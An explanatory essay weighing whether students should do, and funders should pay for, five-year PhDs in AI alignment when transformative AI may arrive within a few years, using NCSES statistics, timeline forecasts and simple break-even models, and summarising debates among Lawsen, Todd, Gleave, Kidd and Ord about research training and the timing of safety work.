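# Whether to fund five-year PhDs in AI alignment when transformative AI may arrive within a few years

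## What a PhD involves and why its length matters for alignment

A PhD is a research degree in which a student works for several years under a professor, the supervisor. The student then submits a thesis, a body of original research that a committee of academics examines. Some PhD students do alignment research, the part of AI safety that involves technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many people in AI safety expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, to arrive in roughly the time a PhD takes.

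A student in the last year of a computer science degree who applies to American universities in December 2026 would receive offers in February and March 2027, accept one by mid-April, and start the programme in August or September. On a five-year schedule, the student would graduate in the summer of 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI systems to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 plausible. If Patel is right, the student would graduate at least two years after AI systems reached that level. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which would give the student about eight working years after graduation.

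### From application to thesis

American programmes admit students once a year, and most deadlines fall in the first half of December. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a guide for junior safety researchers published before the autumn 2025 intake, estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks. The applicant needs three letters of reference and a statement of research interests, and pays about $80 per university. The guide recommends that even people who are unsure whether they want the degree apply, because they can decide the following September, with most of a year's extra information.

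80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, suggests that a competitive applicant to a machine learning PhD has a few publications, such as a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting these may take a year or two as a research assistant. Someone who first considers a PhD in December 2026, with no papers and no professor who could write a reference, could therefore expect to start in 2028 or 2029 and finish in 2033 or 2034.

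In the United States, PhD students spend part of the first two years or so on courses, and often on teaching. They then take a qualifying examination and, once they pass, work on the thesis more or less full time. In much of Europe, a PhD usually lasts three to four years, has little coursework, and assumes that the student already holds a master's degree. Applicants there often apply to a particular supervisor or project, whereas many American computer science departments let students choose a supervisor after they arrive. A student with a master's who starts in Britain in autumn 2027 could finish in 2030 or 2031, a year or two before someone who starts a five-year American PhD at the same time. A student with only a bachelor's degree would lose much of that lead by doing a master's first.

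Five years is slightly optimistic for an American PhD. In the latest official figures, for 2024, the median time to complete a computing doctorate was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and the median age at completion was 30.8. These figures come from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). It uses data from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, the annual federal survey of people who complete research doctorates at American universities. The median was 7.0 years from the start of any graduate study, since nearly three quarters of these graduates had also earned a master's, some of them elsewhere. NCSES reported the same 5.7 years for 2023. A student who starts in September 2027 and takes the median time finishes in about May 2033.

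That number covers only people who finished, so it leaves out those who left after two years for a job. Most of these graduates began around 2018 and worked through the pandemic. The number also covers all of computing, with no separate figure for machine learning.

### Who normally pays

Most doctoral students in computing are funded. NCSES found that 85% of the 2024 graduates had received tuition remission, meaning the university waived some or all of their fees. For living costs, American students typically receive a stipend for teaching or working on a professor's research project, or hold a doctoral grant, which many funders call a fellowship. In Britain the public research councils pay for many places, some through Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a cohort of students in one subject area. In Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, many doctoral students are salaried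 employees. The application guide advises readers not to do a PhD without funding.

In the United States, a PhD student's income depends on a professor's grants, which have become less certain. A university that can't predict its federal research funding for the next few years struggles to promise students five or six years of support, as the Chinese journalist 周 (2026) explains in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*. According to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025. The total number of doctoral students still rose by 0.9%, because earlier, larger cohorts had not yet left. Admissions kept falling. 周 cites a survey by the Association of American Universities in which 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026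 than a year before.

These figures cover all of science, and AI may be doing better than average. 周 also cautions against blaming the whole drop on federal policy, since the job market and competition from other countries affect enrolment too. Still, a student who applies in December 2026 probably faces a smaller intake than one who applied two years earlier, and there are probably more good applicants whom a professor would take if somebody else paid.

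### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

In the field, a person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Timelines are called short when much of the probability falls within about five years. Most published forecasts are about a capability, such as AI that outperforms professionals at desk work, rather than transformative AI itself. Such a capability could exist for some years before the world changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

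Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The evidence that influenced them most was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a similar forecast from Christiano, an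 alignment researcher, who gives a one-in-three chance, absent a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. On forecasts like these, a student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 could still be taking courses when AI systems take over AI research.

Erdil disagrees mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems use a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data more and more efficiently to improve their successors. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side in Patel's debate, thinks it more than 50% likely that this loop will soon produce something like a decade of progress in months. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Even on Erdil's estimate, there is a real possibility that this happens halfway through a five-year PhD.

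Aggregate forecasts fall between the two, or later than both. By roughly the summer of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had reached a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of their distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median falls early in the student's fourth year. A quarter of the probability falls before the end of the first year, between half and three quarters falls before the student has the degree, and another quarter falls more than four years after graduation. The Metaculus definition is awkward because it requires general robotic abilities but not long stretches of independent work. People unusually interested in AI also probably make up a large share of the forecasters.

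A panel of AI experts gave much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert thought it 80% likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Under the survey's strict definition, the system must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it has.

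It seems right to give the late dates somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, had underestimated it even more. In December 2024 the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem until about 2054; it did so in September 2026. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. The expert panel was less sceptical about those effects than its AGI dates suggest. Its members gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least as great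 an impact on society as agriculture did.

The forecasts can also change substantially within an academic year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus median was still 2033 in February 2026 but had moved more than two years earlier by about the summer. In less than three months, Kokotajlo went from giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to expecting one in 2027. A student who applies by the December deadline will have newer evidence by April, when they must answer the offer, and again at the end of each year of the programme, when they can leave. Leaving may upset a supervisor and make that professor warier of the next safety-minded applicant, but the student does not have to commit to all five years at the outset.

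### Research leads and research contributors

How much the delay matters depends on the job the student is training for. A research lead generates and selects ideas, sets a direction and supervises others. A research contributor carries out research in a direction someone else has set, often as an engineer who builds and runs the experiments. In an academic group, the professor is the lead, and a first-year student's role is usually close to a contributor's.

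80,000 Hours treats a PhD as practically the default for people who want to become research leads, because its main benefit is practice at setting and pursuing one's own agenda. For contributors, especially on experimental work, it often recommends a job in software or machine learning engineering instead. Some contributors become leads without a doctorate, and at some large companies the boundary between the two roles has blurred.

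Someone who mainly wants to write code for other people's safety experiments has little reason to spend until 2032 getting a PhD, whatever the forecasts for transformative AI. The case for a five-year PhD depends on the claim that good research leads are scarce, take years to train, and will still need to be human when the training ends.

### The student's question and the funder's

Whether someone should do a PhD in alignment is a different question from whether a funder should spend its next dollar on one, and the answers can differ even for the same student. People discussing alignment PhDs often conflate the two questions.

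The student compares the offers they have. These may include a PhD place with a good supervisor, a training programme (a mentored research placement of a few months to a year outside a degree), or a job at a nonprofit or a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). Personal fit matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours argued that it probably matters more than when advanced AI arrives, though at the time it thought such AI plausible by the end of the 2030s. Circumstances unrelated to alignment, such as immigration status, also matter a great deal. Temporary visa holders made up 58% of the 2024 computing graduates that NCSES counted, and a commenter on the application guide points out that an American degree is one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the country.

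A funder has to ask what would happen without the grant. If a strong department has offered to waive the student's fees and pay a stipend for five years, accepting may be an excellent decision, but a doctoral grant on top of the offer may achieve very little because the student would have done the same research anyway. If the professor has just lost a federal grant and can't take new students, the PhD happens only if the funder pays for it. A funder could consistently believe that many more people should do PhDs in alignment and that universities should keep paying for nearly all of them.

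The student and the foundation also bear risk differently. A student can follow only one plan between 2027 and 2032, while a foundation can divide its money among several forecasts. It can fund six-month placements in case Kokotajlo is right and a few doctorates in case Erdil is. It can also release a grant one year at a time, so that later payments depend on how AI has developed by then.

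## How the expected date of transformative AI changes the value of a PhD

A five-year PhD leaves someone fewer years to do alignment research before transformative AI arrives. It is still worth doing if it improves their later work enough to make up for the lost time. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen estimated how large that improvement would have to be. Lawsen was then a career adviser at 80,000 Hours but wrote the post in a personal capacity.

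### Lawsen's calculation

Lawsen used a Metaculus forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027. The forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, roughly six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If AGI had not already arrived, the chance that it would arrive after a six-year delay was 41/91, or 45%. If work done after AGI is worth nothing, someone who trains for six years before starting work keeps about 45% of the value of their career. The break-even multiplier, which is how many times as valuable training must make their later work to justify the delay, is therefore 91/41, or about 2.2.

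Lawsen mainly wanted to stop people from treating a median as a date. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 7% chance to 2027 itself, and an 11% chance to dates after 2050. Lawsen also thought nobody can forecast AGI reliably, so a student should spread the probability more widely than Metaculus did. A wider spread makes a late arrival more likely, which favours the PhD, but Lawsen acknowledged that it may also make a very early arrival more likely.

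Lawsen didn't name the Metaculus question, but the median fits the one about the first "weakly general" AI system, an easier milestone than the general AI system that forecasters expect around November 2030. In July 2023, the median for the weaker system was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It was June 2028 in a Metaculus snapshot from earlier in 2026, and September 2027 by about the summer. This latest median is within about two months of the one Lawsen used more than three years ago, but Lawsen's was more than four years away at the time, and the latest is nine months away as of December 2026.

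Lawsen's method now requires a much higher multiplier on the same question. Metaculus forecasters give only a 25% chance that such a system arrives after November 2029. Someone who delayed by six years from the summer of 2026 would therefore keep less than a third of the value of their career, even excluding the chance that such a system already exists, and would need a multiplier above three. On the harder question, linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives about a 43% chance of arrival after the summer of 2032. The multiplier is then about 2.3, almost the same as in 2023. The required multiplier depends heavily on which milestone would make the student's work stop mattering.

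### A model with one number for timelines

A simple model makes it easier to compare different timelines. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, provided that it hasn't arrived yet. Let H be the half-life, the number of years after which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after a delay of D years is

s = 2^(−D/H).

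Because the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, someone who finishes a PhD before it arrives can expect as many further working years as when they started. So s is also the share of expected working years that remains after the delay.

PhD students also do research, so the years of the degree aren't entirely lost. Let f be the student's output during the PhD as a fraction of a full-time worker's, and m the multiplier on their output afterwards. If the full-time worker's expected lifetime output is 1, the student produces f(1 − s) during the PhD and ms after it. The two paths are equally good when these add up to 1, which gives

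m = (1 − f(1 − s)) / s.

For a five-year PhD, the results are:

| Half-life H | Chance of arrival each year | Working years kept, s | Break-even multiplier if f = 0 | Break-even multiplier if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 7% | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 years | 5% | 78% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The last row roughly matches Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, and the first matches a median of late 2029. A student who does half a worker's research during the PhD needs to become only about 14% more productive for the rest of their career if the half-life is 14 years, but twice as productive if it is three years. Choosing realistic values of f and m requires evidence about what doctoral students learn and produce.

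The length of the degree matters most when timelines are short. With a half-life of three years and no research output during the degree, a three-year European PhD needs a multiplier of 2.0, while an American PhD of median length (5.7 years) needs 3.7. With a half-life of 14 years, the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.3.

The model also shows why moderate timelines often don't settle whether to do a PhD. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years considered becoming an engineer instead of doing a PhD of four to five years. A half-life of 15 years and a delay of four and a half years give a break-even multiplier of about 1.2, even if the student produces nothing useful during the PhD. The student's other questions, about personal fit and the value of an engineer now compared with a researcher in five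 or six years, mattered more.

Tristan Cook, commenting on Lawsen's post, agreed with its points about personal fit and medians but thought they didn't support its title. Cook argued that if expected dates have moved closer, the best number of PhD students has probably fallen, and each applicant should need a stronger personal fit. Lawsen replied that timelines change the value of the options only a little, whereas fit can change the value of a PhD enormously. The table supports Cook when timelines are short and Lawsen when they are long. Shortening the half-life from 25 years to 20 raises the multiplier from 1.15 to 1.19, which is trivial compared with the difference between a good supervisor and a bad one, but shortening it from ten years to three raises the multiplier from 1.4 to 3.2.

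### Where the model fails

In real forecasts, the yearly chance of arrival usually rises to a peak and then declines in a long tail, rather than staying constant as in the model. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives Kokotajlo's forecast at the time as an example. That forecast, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after January 2033. A constant yearly chance with the same median would leave about 31% after that date, so the long tail makes a PhD look slightly better than the model suggests. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates much earlier.

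The assumption that work becomes worthless on the day AI arrives is also weak. Lawsen thought this very unlikely, particularly under Metaculus's definitions. Metaculus forecasters expect a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the middle half of their distribution runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. Someone who graduates in that interval might still do useful work, although AI systems might be doing much of the research by then.

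The model also assumes that the alternative to a PhD is five years of fully productive work. But as Lawsen pointed out, people who take a job spend much of the first couple of years learning the basics. If g is their output in those five years as a fraction of their later output, the break-even multiplier becomes 1 + (g − f)(1 − s)/s. With a half-life of three years and f = 0.5, lowering g from 1 to 0.75 lowers the multiplier from 2.1 to 1.5. If g is also 0.5, the PhD doesn't reduce output during those years, and any lasting improvement justifies it. However, people improve in jobs too, so the multiplier has to compare a new PhD graduate with the same person after five years of work, rather than with that person at 22.

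The model also leaves out retirement. Limiting careers to 40 years barely changes the result for short half-lives, but it raises the multiplier for a half-life of 14 years from 1.28 to 1.34.

Uncertainty about which half-life to use is a more serious problem. Suppose a student thinks half-lives of three and 14 years are equally likely, and would produce nothing during the PhD. If every working year is equally valuable, the break-even multiplier is about 1.4, because most of the student's expected working years are in the 14-year case. If a whole career is equally valuable in both cases, so that each year is worth more in the three-year case, the multiplier is about 1.8. To choose between these figures, the student has to decide how valuable work is when AI comes early.

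### "Within ten years" and "in ten years"

Discussions of PhDs often confuse forecasts that transformative AI will arrive within ten years with forecasts that it will arrive in ten years. One example is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024), which mainly sets out Adam Gleave's views. Gleave thought that spending about five years becoming a research lead was unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much more attractive with a ten-year timeframe, because about five years would remain for research. A commenter objected that this holds only if AI arrives in about ten years, because AI that arrives within ten years could come in nine years or in one.

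A five-year PhD is much harder to justify if transformative AI could arrive at any time within ten years than if it will arrive in exactly ten. If it will arrive in exactly ten years, a student who produces nothing useful before graduating has five working years instead of ten, so the PhD must double their yearly output to break even. If AI is certain to arrive within ten years and equally likely to come at any point, the same student has a 50% chance of graduating before it arrives. Their expected working time is 1.25 years, compared with five years if they start work immediately, so the PhD must quadruple their yearly output to break even.

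The commenter's own example, a half-life of ten years, is better for the PhD than either of these cases. AI might arrive during the first year of the degree, but there is a 50% chance that it will take more than ten years, perhaps many more. The student keeps 71% of their expected working years and needs a multiplier of only 1.4. A forecast of AI "within ten years" can therefore make a PhD look like a terrible choice or a fairly small sacrifice, depending on how much probability lies beyond the tenth year.

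Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD that makes someone's research three times as good is worthwhile even if it halves their research time. This holds if AI arrives in exactly ten years, since the student would produce 1.5 times as much value as without the PhD. But if AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in those ten years, a five-year PhD leaves on average only a quarter of the research time, so the student would produce only 0.75 times as much value.

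### Whether early work is worth more

The calculations so far treat a year of alignment research in 2028 as equal to one in 2033. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected to this in a 2023 comment under Lawsen's post. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. Work that helps the community grow is therefore worth perhaps 10–20% more for each year earlier it happens. Todd concluded that a year of labour in 2023 was worth "3-10x" a year ten years later, all else equal.

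That range is somewhat too high for the growth rates Todd gave. Ten years of growth multiplies the community by 2.6 at 10% a year and by 6.2 at 20%. Tenfold growth requires about 26% a year. Todd's range is easier to defend if growth starts at 40% and slows later. For instance, five years at 40% followed by five at 12% multiplies the community by 9.5.

Even the lower rates make a big difference to the case for a PhD. If work loses a fixed share of its value with each year of delay, dividing s by the growth over five years extends the model to cover it. That growth is a factor of 1.6 at 10% a year and 2.5 at 20%. For a student who produces half as much as a full-time worker during a five-year PhD, the break-even multipliers become:

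| Half-life H | Work equally valuable in every year | Early work worth 10% more per year | Early work worth 20% more per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 14 years | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With a half-life of ten or 14 years, a 10% annual premium on early work lowers the value of a PhD more than the risk that AI will arrive during the degree. So someone who doubts short timelines could still have good reason to skip the PhD if they believe the field is growing fast and this growth makes later work much less valuable.

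Todd also argued that some research results have to come before others, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years. This is plausible for research that builds on a long chain of earlier findings, but it is hard to say how much it matters. Ord considered the same effect in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) and was less certain about it than about any of the others he discussed. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years early at most. PhD students can also contribute to the chain of findings while they study.

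Lawsen replied that Todd's growth example was about community building. Delaying a year of community building doesn't make someone better at it, whereas a PhD is supposed to make them better at research. A PhD also mostly replaces a person's most junior years. Lawsen added that research leads might become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. For someone who would become a good lead, growth could then reduce or even reverse the extra value of early work. For someone who would work as a research contributor, growth probably adds people who could do the same job, so Todd's argument is stronger.

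Lawsen also argued that people who work shortly before AGI arrives will have a much better idea of what it looks like. In 2014, Ord had used the term nearsightedness for the problem facing people who work too early. They may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. Growing the movement or finding a better direction, however, could be ten times as valuable if done early. He also included education among the things to do early, because people benefit from it for longer.

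When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, more than 25 years away. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait in 2026, because researchers can run experiments on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. The post *"Endgame safety" for AGI* also rejects the argument that resources should move away from current safety work because later researchers will know more. Knowing more in 2032 helps only if enough time is left to use the knowledge. Still, a student who chooses a thesis topic in 2029 will know more about which problems matter than one who chose in 2027, and a doctorate usually lets students choose after their first courses.

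Todd accepted that work can become more valuable closer to AGI. Lawsen raised two points about changing one's mind, but was unsure which side they favoured. The first is that leaving a PhD is easier than entering one, so a student whose timelines suddenly shorten can take a job. The tables therefore overstate the downside of starting a PhD, because they assume that the student stays for five years whatever happens. The second point favours acting as if timelines are short, because someone who does so can still apply for a PhD if AGI turns out to be further away, but someone who learns that AGI is close only when it arrives can't go back and start work earlier.

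### Giving extra weight to short timelines

Todd went further and argued that people should act as if timelines are shorter than they believe, because the community can have more impact if AI comes soon. In Todd's example, a person assigns equal probability to timelines under ten years, medium timelines and long ones, and the best allocation of people's effort might be something like 70%, 15% and 15%. If effort should be proportional to probability times impact, this split implies that the same effort achieves nearly five times as much when timelines are short.

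Todd's three cases can be roughly represented by half-lives of three, ten and 14 years. If the cases have equal weights and a whole career counts equally in each, a five-year PhD during which the student produces nothing needs a multiplier of 1.7. With Todd's weights, it needs 2.3. If f is 0.5, the required multiplier is 1.3 with equal weights and 1.6 with Todd's. Weights like Todd's should therefore lead some people to decide against a PhD, but they wouldn't rule out a degree that makes someone twice as productive as they would otherwise have been.

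Short timelines get extra weight partly because the people already working on AI's risks matter more if transformative AI is two years away than if it is 15 years away. Over 15 years, many more people, probably including heads of government, will start working on those risks. Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready.

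In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that short timelines don't obviously have more leverage, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Short timelines may have more leverage because they are neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But longer timelines give people concerned about AI more time to build up resources before the critical period. A PhD is one way to build up resources, and it is valuable mainly when there is time to use them.

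Whether short timelines are neglected also depends on what others are already doing. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI will come soon, but that people working on AI risk may have gone past hedging and started betting on it. Ord admits this is hard to know without seeing the whole portfolio of work. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. Without such figures, 70/15/15 is a guess about how the community should allocate its effort, and it is unclear how far the current allocation is from it.

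In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd proposed a way for individuals to choose a plan when they are unsure when AGI will arrive. They write down the probability that it arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The "~" allows for blending plans, for example by choosing research that is useful soon and also prepares them for a longer career.

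Kidd thought many newcomers were dropping everything for projects that might help if AI came soon, although they didn't have the skills to contribute much then. For such a person, a PhD could be the best choice even if long timelines were less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI comes in 2028 and a 40% chance that it comes in 2040. Taking a job now would achieve 1 unit of impact if AGI comes in 2028, and a PhD would achieve 2 units if it comes in 2040. Kidd's procedure multiplies each impact by its probability, which gives 0.6 for the job and 0.8 for the PhD.

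However, the procedure omits the value each plan would have if the other date turned out to be right. If the person who takes a job would achieve 1.4 units by 2040, the job's full expected value is 0.6 + 0.56, or 1.16. If the PhD student would achieve 0.2 units by 2028, the PhD's full expected value is 0.12 + 0.8, or 0.92, so the job now has the higher value. Anyone using the procedure should therefore estimate every plan's impact for every date.

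Several commenters on Kidd's post thought it made long plans look too good. One argued that newcomers overestimate how many years of experience they need, since a few people had contributed usefully in their first year, although most of them already had a background in machine learning. The same commenter added that being one of 300 researchers in a field seems more useful than being one of 1,500. Another often heard aspiring researchers say they were choosing a PhD because they could do nothing if timelines were short. This commenter thought they underestimated what they could do outside research, for example in governance or outreach.

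The choice of dates can also bias the result. A commenter who thought AGI would most likely come in less than five years asked why Kidd hadn't chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that the original dates reflected community opinion and that people could choose others. A student using Kidd's dates in December 2026 would have one date less than 13 months away and the next in the year they graduate, though much of the probability now lies between them. Estimating year by year would take more work but would avoid this gap.

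Other commenters wanted people to plan for what they would learn along the way. One suggested comparing policies, such as working for a few years on the assumption that transformative AI will come soon and changing course if it doesn't. Another pointed out that people learn more about timelines, or about their own abilities, from some plans than from others. Someone who has never done research learns little by estimating their impact as a research lead in 2040, and would learn much more from an internship or a first paper before committing years to a PhD.

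In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) instead asks when people's actions will most affect how AI turns out, which he calls decision importance. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be automated by March 2031, but he endorsed a later distribution for decision importance: about 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. A student who graduates in the summer of 2032 would still have slightly more than 60% of it ahead of them, which implies a break-even multiplier of about 1.6 if they produce nothing during the PhD. Treating the automation of AI research as the deadline would give a multiplier above 2. Levin uses the same figures to show that a master's degree can be worth its delay, but argues that leverage changes the result dramatically, partly because short timelines are more neglected.

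Ord's forecast is more favourable to slow projects. It gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. *Broad Timelines* lists completing a PhD among the things that can pay off well if there is time. But Ord warns that the greater value of work done now can sometimes matter more than the chance of being too late. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time once they consider timelines.

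In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that having ten or 100 times the impact would easily make up for this. Multipliers that large are more plausible for founding a research field or a movement than for a typical PhD. Ord also thinks that people give too much weight to the regret of spending years on something that AI makes obsolete. If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, and there is a 50% chance that it arrives within ten years, then there is a 29% chance that it arrives before a student finishes a five-year PhD. Even if it does, starting the degree could still have been the better decision.

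## What doctoral students learn and produce before they graduate

In the break-even formula, f is students' research output during the PhD and m is the multiplier on their output afterwards. Students' published papers give some idea of f. There is much less evidence on m, and most of it is experienced researchers' opinions about how people learn to choose research problems.

### Learning to judge ideas

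Adam Gleave did a PhD at Berkeley and then founded FAR.AI, an alignment nonprofit. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues that the field is short of research leads because few people can develop a compelling new research agenda and help others learn to do the same. Strong engineers and mathematicians don't necessarily have this skill.

Gleave thinks people learn to judge research ideas by judging many of them and finding out how good their judgements were. For someone working alone, testing one idea can easily take six months, which leaves room for only ten tests in five years. An experienced mentor can often recognise a dead end immediately, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback on more than 200 over the degree. The mentor also explains the reasoning, and the student can try to predict what other professors, postdocs and senior students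 would think. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

The degree also gives students freedom. Gleave describes three to five years of almost guaranteed funding, during which a student with a hands-off supervisor can work on nearly anything. That is enough time to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas, although Gleave says many students waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work.

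Asking a mentor takes far less work than running an experiment, but the mentor can only predict what the experiment would show. A student whose supervisor mainly judges whether a conference would accept the paper will learn to predict what conferences accept. Gleave concedes that PhDs are excellent at teaching students to predict whether a project will work, but do very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety, unless other people in the department care about alignment. Most students have to learn that elsewhere, for instance at safety conferences or through an internship. This is a large gap in the training of someone who wants to lead alignment research.

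A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought developing and evaluating research programmes usually takes less than 1% of a PhD student's working time. Over five years, 1% is roughly 100 hours. Gleave's minimum for useful mentorship, an hour every other week, comes to about 130 hours. The two may therefore roughly agree on how much of this teaching a student gets but disagree on its value.

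*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, describes the same arrangement less favourably. It says that students often work alone, wait months or years to learn whether a project succeeded, and meet perhaps once a week with a supervisor who may not know their area well. The essay still counts research taste, the ability to generate and judge ideas, as a good reason to do the degree, but it warns that students hired for a particular grant may have little freedom to choose their ideas. This weakens the case for the shorter European PhDs, which more often tie students to a project from the start.

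Gleave concedes that about five years of training looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within that time, and that the field may not need many more research agendas. If the current approaches are roughly sufficient, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them up, which research contributors can do.

If transformative AI arrives early, the order in which students learn makes that worse for the PhD than its five-year length implies. Gleave advises students to begin with other people's ideas, under a junior professor, a postdoc or a senior student, and to work more on their own ideas after the first year or two. They develop a research agenda later still. If transformative AI arrives in a student's second year, the student will mostly have learned to carry out research, and Gleave thinks companies often teach the engineering side of that faster and better.

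### What a poor supervisor teaches

A commenter under Gleave's post thought the most important objection was that many PhDs make people worse at research. The commenter said many programmes teach bad methods of inference, reward writing that sounds clever over writing that explains, and encourage students to fight over who owns an idea, and that some give students an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter would prefer almost any other job to a PhD under someone who doesn't do clear, honest and high-quality research. If the commenter is right about these programmes, m can be below one, and such a degree is a bad choice even for a student who expects to work for another 40 years.

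Someone replied that applicants should indeed avoid such supervisors and that some groups put publication above everything else, but defended ordinary PhDs as well as excellent ones. PhDs drill students in comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with several random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. This person often found these practices missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. Students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, so a mediocre supervisor doesn't determine everything they learn.

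Both sides relied on personal experience, and both could be right. Confidence intervals help a student avoid mistaking noise for a result, but a student who uses them can still choose an unimportant question or oversell the answer. Applicants can learn a lot about this risk in advance by reading a supervisor's papers closely and asking current and former students hard questions. Another commenter's only advice for prospective students was that "you don't actually have to do what the professor says."

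### Research that students have led

In December 2022, Collin Burns, a second-year PhD student at Berkeley, led *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, an early example of student research in alignment. Burns and three co-authors studied activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They searched for a pattern in the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, and used it to estimate what the model treated as true, regardless of what it wrote. A year later, Burns was the first author of an OpenAI paper on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones.

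Jacob Steinhardt, one of Burns's co-authors, also supervised Alexander Pan, who joined the 2022 class of doctoral fellows shortly before starting at Berkeley (Future of Life Institute, *Alexander Pan*). In December of his third year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations (*LatentQA*, 2024). Earlier tools typically returned only a number or a single token (a word or part of a word), which limited what researchers could learn from them.

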